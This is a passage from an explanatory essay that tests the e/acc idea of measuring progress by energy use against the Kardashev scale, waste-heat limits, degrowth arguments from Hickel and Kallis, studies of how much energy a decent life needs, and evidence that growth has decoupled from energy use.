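However, energy use is very easy to game in the usual sense of raising a number without improving what it is supposed to measure, because wasting energy also raises it. Two cities with the same climate might each have 100,000 homes kept at 21°C. In one, the homes have thin walls and draughty windows, and each needs 20,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year. In the other, every home is insulated and needs 5,000. The residents are equally comfortable, but the first city draws an average of about 228 megawatts for heating and the second about 57, so by Verdon's measure the draughty city is four times as advanced in this respect.

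Verdon might reply that progress should be measured by the energy a city can harness, and that the insulated city now has 171 megawatts to spare for factories or computers. This is sensible for insulation, but it changes the measure from energy used to energy available for other purposes. And if the residents decide that they have enough factories, close a power station and spend the savings on a school, their energy use falls although they may be better off. A commenter on the LessWrong essay compared the mistake of measuring progress by energy use to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had said that lines of code are "spent" rather than produced, and the same is true of the energy a city uses.

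Verdon reasons this way himself about engineering. He told Fridman that running ordinary deep learning on a quantum computer would be like sending something across a city by putting it on a rocket into orbit and back. "Just use a delivery truck," he said. Nobody should use the rocket, because it would take far more energy to deliver the same parcel.

Verdon's company, Extropic, raises the same problem because its selling point is computing that needs less energy. In the interview he contrasted its hardware with quantum computers, which use a lot of energy to keep pumping out noise. If Extropic succeeds, its customers will be able to do the same calculations with less power, which would be a step backwards for civilisation if progress were measured strictly by energy use.

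Verdon didn't discuss this tension with Fridman, but he could give a good reply. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Cheaper computing could likewise lead people to run so much more AI that total energy use rises. Extropic's work would then fit the goal of climbing the Kardashev scale.

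Whether this happens depends on how much more of the product people want. Demand for AI may grow for a long time, but most people with cheap heating would not heat their homes beyond a comfortable temperature. Even where total energy use does rise, people benefit from the additional computing, and the extra energy is only an input needed to produce it. A chip that let them do ten times as many useful calculations with the same electricity would be an improvement, even though energy use had not increased.

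### The Kardashev arithmetic

The Kardashev scale turns Verdon's measure into a long-term target. Kardashev's three types are very far apart, so the astronomer Carl Sagan proposed a formula for the steps in between:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

P is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. A Type I civilisation uses 10^16 watts, Type II uses 10^26 and Type III uses 10^36. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. The logarithm of that is 13.3, which gives K ≈ 0.73.

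The Kardashev scale is logarithmic, so a rise from 0.73 to 0.74 takes about 26 per cent more power. Halving the world's energy use through home insulation and more efficient machines would lower humanity's score only from 0.73 to 0.70. The formula doesn't account for how power is used, so a war economy and a peaceful one with the same consumption get the same score.

Reaching Type I would require 500 times as much power as is used today. At 2.3 per cent growth a year, which multiplies energy use by ten every century, that would take about 270 years (ln 500 divided by ln 1.023). Verdon's sunlight-based definition of Type I requires more power, roughly 1.7 × 10^17 watts, which would take about 400 years to reach at the same growth rate.

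The physicist Tom Murphy uses the same growth rate to show why this can't happen on the Earth's surface. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. The planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get hotter to radiate more. The Earth now absorbs and re-emits about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. An extra 10^16 watts from nuclear reactors would add about 8 per cent to that. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the surface would warm by about 2 per cent on the absolute scale, or nearly 6°C. At Verdon's Type I, the same rough calculation gives an average surface temperature above 80°C, and Murphy calculates that the oceans would reach boiling point in about 400 years.

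Replacing coal with nuclear fission, e/acc's preferred source in the short term, would not prevent this warming, because carbon dioxide doesn't cause it. Solar panels on the ground largely avoid the problem, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but they can't collect more sunlight than arrives. Murphy's calculation shows that energy use on the Earth has a ceiling, which steady growth would reach within a few centuries. It is not a forecast, since energy use would stop growing long before the seas boiled.

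The obvious reply to Murphy's objection is to expand energy use beyond Earth. Jezos and bayeslord write that "most free energy lies outwards", and Verdon's swarm of solar-powered computers would radiate its heat directly into space. This answers the part of the objection about heat, provided that the energy is used in space, because energy beamed down to Earth would warm the planet like any other energy used here.

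Energy use can't keep growing at the same rate forever. At 2.3 per cent a year, a Type I civilisation would become Type II in about 1,000 years and Type III in another 1,000. The galaxy is around 100,000 light-years across, so nobody could reach most of it in that time. Verdon accepts limits of this kind, and told Fridman that the speed of light restricts "our ability to grow". Long before then, most of the growth would happen in orbit, while people on the ground lived with a roughly fixed supply of energy. They might still cure diseases, write books and build better machines for thousands of years, but none of this would count as progress on Verdon's measure.

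## Whether degrowth is what e/acc says it is

By Verdon's measure, a society whose energy use stays level has stopped progressing. Supporters of degrowth want rich countries to deliberately use less energy, so the two camps disagree, whether or not e/acc's founders had degrowth in mind in 2022. But e/acc may not describe degrowth fairly.

### What degrowth would shrink

Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist, is one of degrowth's best-known defenders. In *What does degrowth mean* (2021), he says degrowth aims to reduce "throughput", the flow of materials and energy through an economy. He would scale down production he considers destructive or unnecessary, such as SUVs, arms, beef, advertising and goods designed to wear out early, and expand healthcare and education. To prevent unemployment, he proposes a shorter working week, retraining and a guaranteed job at a living wage.

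Hickel writes that many poor countries need more energy and resources, so an accelerationist who says Bangladesh should build power stations is not contradicting him. He also thinks rich countries owe part of their consumption to cheap labour and materials from poorer ones, and that paying fair prices would itself shrink rich economies.

But e/acc is right on the main point. Hickel wants rich countries to use less energy in total, which is incompatible with climbing the Kardashev scale. He says cutting GDP is not the aim, but he accepts that growth would probably slow and GDP might fall. In an interview quoted by degrowth.info, a website associated with the movement, he says societies can do better with "substantially less energy use, less material use, and less aggregate output".

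Supporters of degrowth complain that critics attack a caricature. Parrique (2025) collects examples in *Defining degrowth*, including "centrally planned recession" and "eco-austerity". Hickel replies that recessions throw people out of work and destroy useful services along with useless ones. But he also says that it is a disaster when an economy that depends on growth stops growing. His defence therefore requires a country to make its jobs, pensions and public debt independent of growth before its economy shrinks, or at least while it does. No rich country has done this, and critics who point that out have a better argument than those who call degrowth a recession.

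Verdon and bayeslord's argument against central control also applies to degrowth. Someone would have to decide that SUVs are dispensable and hospital scanners are not, and then decide thousands of less obvious cases. Hickel wants democratic decisions, which would make the planners more accountable but would not give them the information they lack.

### Malthus and Kallis

Malthus worried about births, whereas Hickel blames ecological damage on an economic system that has to keep expanding and says explicitly that human beings as such are not the cause. Malthus also opposed poor relief, while Hickel wants much more redistribution.

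The ecological economist Giorgos Kallis, another leading degrowth writer, argues in his 2019 book *Limits: Why Malthus Was Wrong and Why Environmentalists Should Care* that Malthus discovered unlimited wants, not natural limits. In *Questioning our limits to leave scarcity behind*, an interview with Green European Journal, he describes Malthus as a clergyman who thought a growing population was good and used the threat of hunger to keep the poor working. He says economists later dropped the religion but kept the duty to expand across the Earth's surface "and beyond".

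If Kallis is right, e/acc is closer to Malthus than degrowth is, because e/acc wants a larger population and settlements on other planets. That depends on an unusual reading of Malthus, since most people have taken him to be describing a limit. Under either reading, degrowth differs from Malthus on births and on the poor.

Kallis wants people to choose their limits instead of attributing them to nature. In his example, gravity determines what happens to someone who jumps off a skyscraper, but the person decides whether to jump. Verdon left out that decision when he made his comparison with gravity in the interview with Fridman.

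Kallis also concedes that one strand of degrowth holds that food, resources and energy are running out, which helps e/acc's case. He says most degrowth scholars, himself included until recently, treated this as the same idea as self-limitation. Federico Demaria, who co-edited an earlier degrowth book with Kallis, wrote in a 2021 article for the Catalan university UOC that key resources are limited and that many are peaking, "including oil and phosphorus". It is fair to call that argument Malthusian in the broad sense of the word.

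### Ceilings

The best e/acc reply is that Malthus underestimated what people would invent, and that anyone who sets a fixed limit on resources repeats his mistake. The world's population has grown roughly eightfold since 1798, and people on average eat better, largely because of synthetic fertiliser, improved crops and machinery. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. All five became cheaper after inflation, so Ehrlich lost, though he would have won in many other decades. Demaria's example of oil has not held up so far either. World oil demand rose by about 650,000 barrels a day in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

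This is a strong reply to someone who says the world is about to run out of copper. As copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so miners look for more, manufacturers use less and engineers try substitutes. It is a much weaker reply to someone worried about carbon dioxide. Companies pay nothing to emit it unless a government makes them pay, so no rising price discourages emissions. Inventors can still solve the problem, but the market doesn't reward them for it as it did for replacing expensive metals.

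A limit on carbon dioxide is also not a limit on energy, since reactors and solar panels emit very little. Hickel concedes that a country can cut its emissions by replacing fossil fuels while its economy grows. He objects that it can't do so fast enough, because a growing economy keeps adding demand that the new power stations have to meet. The history of failed predictions about resources can't settle whether he is right about the speed. Waste heat does limit energy use itself, but that limit is centuries away and gives nobody a reason to use less today.

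### Environmentalists who want growth

Many environmentalists reject degrowth. "An Ecomodernist Manifesto" (2015), by eighteen scientists and writers including Stewart Brand and Ted Nordhaus, argues that people should farm and build more intensively and use plentiful clean energy, including nuclear power, so that humanity can prosper while leaving more land to nature. In 2013 James Hansen and three other climate scientists wrote an open letter asking environmentalists to support nuclear power. Like e/acc, these people support fission, and any disagreement between them and e/acc is about what the energy is for.

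Hickel describes "green growth", the hope of expanding the economy while reducing its environmental damage, as the dominant view in mainstream economics, and he offers degrowth as the alternative. Anyone who treats environmentalism and degrowth as one movement therefore has to ignore whom degrowth advocates say they are arguing against.

### How much energy people need

Whether degrowth would hold civilisation back depends partly on what people in rich countries get from the energy they use now. In *Human well-being and per capita energy use*, Jackson and colleagues (2022) compared 140 countries on nine measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness, food supply and sanitation, using data from 1971 to 2018. For each measure, they looked at the best results countries achieved at each level of energy use per person, and at the point where using more energy no longer improved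 those results.

On eight of the nine measures, the best results rose steeply and then levelled off somewhere between 10 and 75 gigajoules (GJ) per person a year. Air quality kept improving up to 125 GJ. The world average was 79 GJ, or about 2.5 kilowatts of continuous use. Americans averaged 284 GJ, according to Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* (2022). Danes, who live longer than Americans, used about 125 GJ. Jackson and colleagues concluded that 79 GJ each, shared equally, could in principle bring everyone to at least 95 per cent of the best performance on every measure.

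The estimate applies only "in principle" because it assumes that nothing else, such as bad government or a shortage of doctors, holds a country back. The method follows the best performers, so it shows what some countries have managed at a given level of energy use, not what a typical country would manage. It also can't show what would happen if Americans, whose suburbs depend on cars, cut their energy use by the 72 per cent needed to reach 79 GJ. The ten countries that did best for the energy they used include Bangladesh and Cuba, which many people leave for countries that use far more energy.

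Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, in *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), listed what a decent life requires and added up the energy needed to supply it. Their list allows each person 15 square metres of living space in a household of four, 50 litres of water a day, 4 kilograms of new clothes a year and between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres of travel a year, mostly without a private car. Each household gets a fridge-freezer and one laptop. The total also covers hospitals, schools and the energy used to make all these things.

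The total was between 13 and 18.4 GJ per person a year, depending mostly on climate and how far people must travel. The world total for 2050 was 149 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion gigajoules), over 60 per cent less than people used when the paper appeared, despite a larger population. These figures are for final energy, the electricity and fuel that reach the user. Jackson and colleagues counted primary energy, which includes what power stations lose as heat, so the figures aren't directly comparable with theirs.

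Such a low figure requires extreme assumptions. The model replaces all the world's housing with advanced new buildings and uses the most efficient available technology everywhere. With somewhat larger homes, more meat and flying, and less advanced technology, the energy requirement rises to about 40 GJ per person, or just under 400 exajoules worldwide. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that such models tend to underestimate energy needs, since it is easier to forget something people need than to count it twice.

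The model also describes a world where the efficient technology has already been developed. It allows about 0.4 GJ per person a year for networks and data centres, roughly 110 kilowatt-hours, and leaves little energy for the research and failed experiments that would produce the next generation of machines. An accelerationist could fairly ask who would invent this technology if rich countries had cut their consumption to the minimum.

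Today's countries provide stronger evidence for e/acc. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues found that every country falling short of their minimum had a GDP below $6,000 per person, while countries above $15,000 used between about 2 and 15 times the minimum. So no country has yet become rich on anything like 15 GJ per person. An abstract reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Satisfying Human Needs at Low Energy Use* similarly reports that no country meets its people's needs at a sustainable level of energy use. It suggests that better public services could make this possible, and reports that high energy use alone doesn't guarantee that people's needs are met.

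More energy can save poor people's lives. In 2019 about 759 million people had no electricity and 2.6 billion had no clean cooking fuel, according to World Bank figures quoted by Cool Coalition (2022). Around 4 million people a year die from conditions caused by indoor air pollution. "Degrowth is death" would be close to the truth if anyone proposed to cut these households' energy use, but Hickel proposes to increase it. It is hard to see how Americans would be in danger if they cut their energy use to the Danish level.

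Still, that doesn't mean everyone should use as much energy as Americans do. If the 8.5 billion people expected in 2030 each used 284 GJ, the world would need nearly four times as much energy as it uses now. Jackson said this could be catastrophic for the environment even with renewables, because of the land and materials required. Nuclear power, e/acc's preferred source, would need much less land, so his warning applies less to it.

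### Growth without more energy

Total energy use equals economic output multiplied by energy intensity, the energy needed for each unit of output. In 2025 world GDP grew by 3.1 per cent and energy demand by 1.3 per cent, the IEA reported, so intensity fell by nearly 2 per cent. Keeping energy use level at that rate of growth would have required a 3 per cent fall. Another IEA report, *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026), says that the world uses about 30 per cent less energy per unit of output than in 2000.

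Some rich countries have gone further and grown without using more energy. In the United States, primary energy use has stayed roughly flat since the oil shocks of the 1970s while GDP has kept growing, according to *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*, on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website. Sweden's GDP per person has risen substantially since 1995, but its energy use has barely changed, as Our World in Data's *A number of countries have decoupled economic growth from energy use* shows. Because Verdon measures progress by energy use, Sweden would count as having hardly progressed over that period.

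Researchers disagree about how much of the apparent decoupling of economic growth from energy use is real. A country can lower its recorded energy use by closing its steelworks and importing steel. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues wrote in 2020 that apparent decoupling normally turns out to be an artefact of leaving out imports. In 2021 Hannah Ritchie concluded that a number of countries had decoupled growth from energy use even with imports counted. Both can be right if most cases disappear when imports are counted and some remain. Those remaining cases are enough to refute the claim that a rich economy can't grow without using more energy.

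If Sweden can grow on a steady supply of energy, that counts against both camps. Some degrowth authors suppose that a country must shrink its economy to stop its energy use rising, while e/acc supposes that it needs ever more energy to prosper. Growth without rising energy use may not last, since US energy demand rose by more than 2 per cent in 2025, partly because of a cold winter and data centres.

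For the climate, emissions matter more than energy use. The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British research group, studied 113 countries (Euronews, 2025). In 43 of them, emissions fell while the economy grew, up from 32 before the 2015 Paris climate agreement, according to National Sustainability News' *Global economy decouples emissions from growth*. But Hickel is right that decoupling has been too slow, since world emissions from energy still rose by 0.4 per cent in 2025, to a record of more than 38 billion tonnes.

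Shrinking the economy would cut emissions faster. In 2025 the world's emissions per unit of output fell by about 2.6 per cent. At that rate, a country growing by 2 per cent a year would cut its emissions by less than 1 per cent a year, and a country shrinking by 2 per cent a year would cut them by about 4.5 per cent. But after ten years, the growing country's output would be 22 per cent higher than at the start, and the shrinking country's would be 18 per cent lower. The growing country could match the shrinking country's emissions cuts if it reduced emissions per unit of output by 6.4 per cent a year.

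Rikard Warlenius, an environmental scientist, has criticised Hickel and Kallis for assuming that emissions per unit of output can't fall by more than 4 per cent a year. He calculated that under this assumption, and with incomes converging across the world, rich countries would have to shrink their economies by more than 90 per cent to keep warming to 2°C. Few people would vote for a contraction of that size. He also pointed out that some countries have already exceeded the 4 per cent rate. China seems to have done so in 2025, when its emissions fell by about 0.5 per cent while its economy grew by roughly 5 per cent. Nobody knows whether the whole world could sustain that rate for decades, though a voluntary contraction of a rich economy is also untested.

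The research behind degrowth is also thinner than its confident tone suggests. Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh reviewed 561 studies in 2024 and judged that almost 90 per cent offered opinions rather than analysis. Few used data, and fewer used formal models. Jonathan Moyer modelled contraction and projected that far-reaching degrowth would increase extreme poverty. Hickel could answer that fairer prices for poor countries' exports would prevent this, but his case would then depend on reforming world trade as well as lowering consumption. Work by energy researchers such as Millward-Hopkins, who don't necessarily use the degrowth label, is more rigorous, but it estimates how little energy people could live on and not how a country would reduce its use to that level.

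### Managing and innovating

In his milder criticism, that degrowth supporters manage while Musk innovates, Verdon groups degrowth with ESG. The pairing is odd because ESG investors put money into growing companies, while Hickel wants to take large parts of the economy out of the market.

Tesla is also an awkward example of innovation without management. The US Department of Energy lent the company $465 million in 2010, which Tesla repaid early, in 2013. California and several other states require carmakers to sell a certain share of zero-emission vehicles or buy credits from companies that exceed that share. In 2020, its first profitable full year, Tesla made a net profit of about $0.7 billion, but it would have lost money without the roughly $1.6 billion it earned from selling regulatory credits.

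Solar power has a similar history. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for twenty years. Manufacturers, especially in China and often with state support, built factories to meet the resulting demand, and the price of panels fell by around 90 per cent during the 2010s. By 2025 solar was meeting more than a quarter of the growth in the world's energy demand, the largest share of any source.

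Verdon could reply that governments didn't design the Model S, and that public money has also backed failures. The solar company Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a federal loan guarantee of $535 million. This is a good argument for letting companies compete instead of having officials pick the winner, but it doesn't show that the companies would have grown as fast without the rules and subsidies that created their customers. Degrowth supporters need innovation too, since Millward-Hopkins and colleagues' low-energy world requires better buildings and vehicles than most people have today. A carbon tax fits neither side of Verdon's choice, because a government imposes it but it rewards whoever finds the cheapest way to stop polluting.
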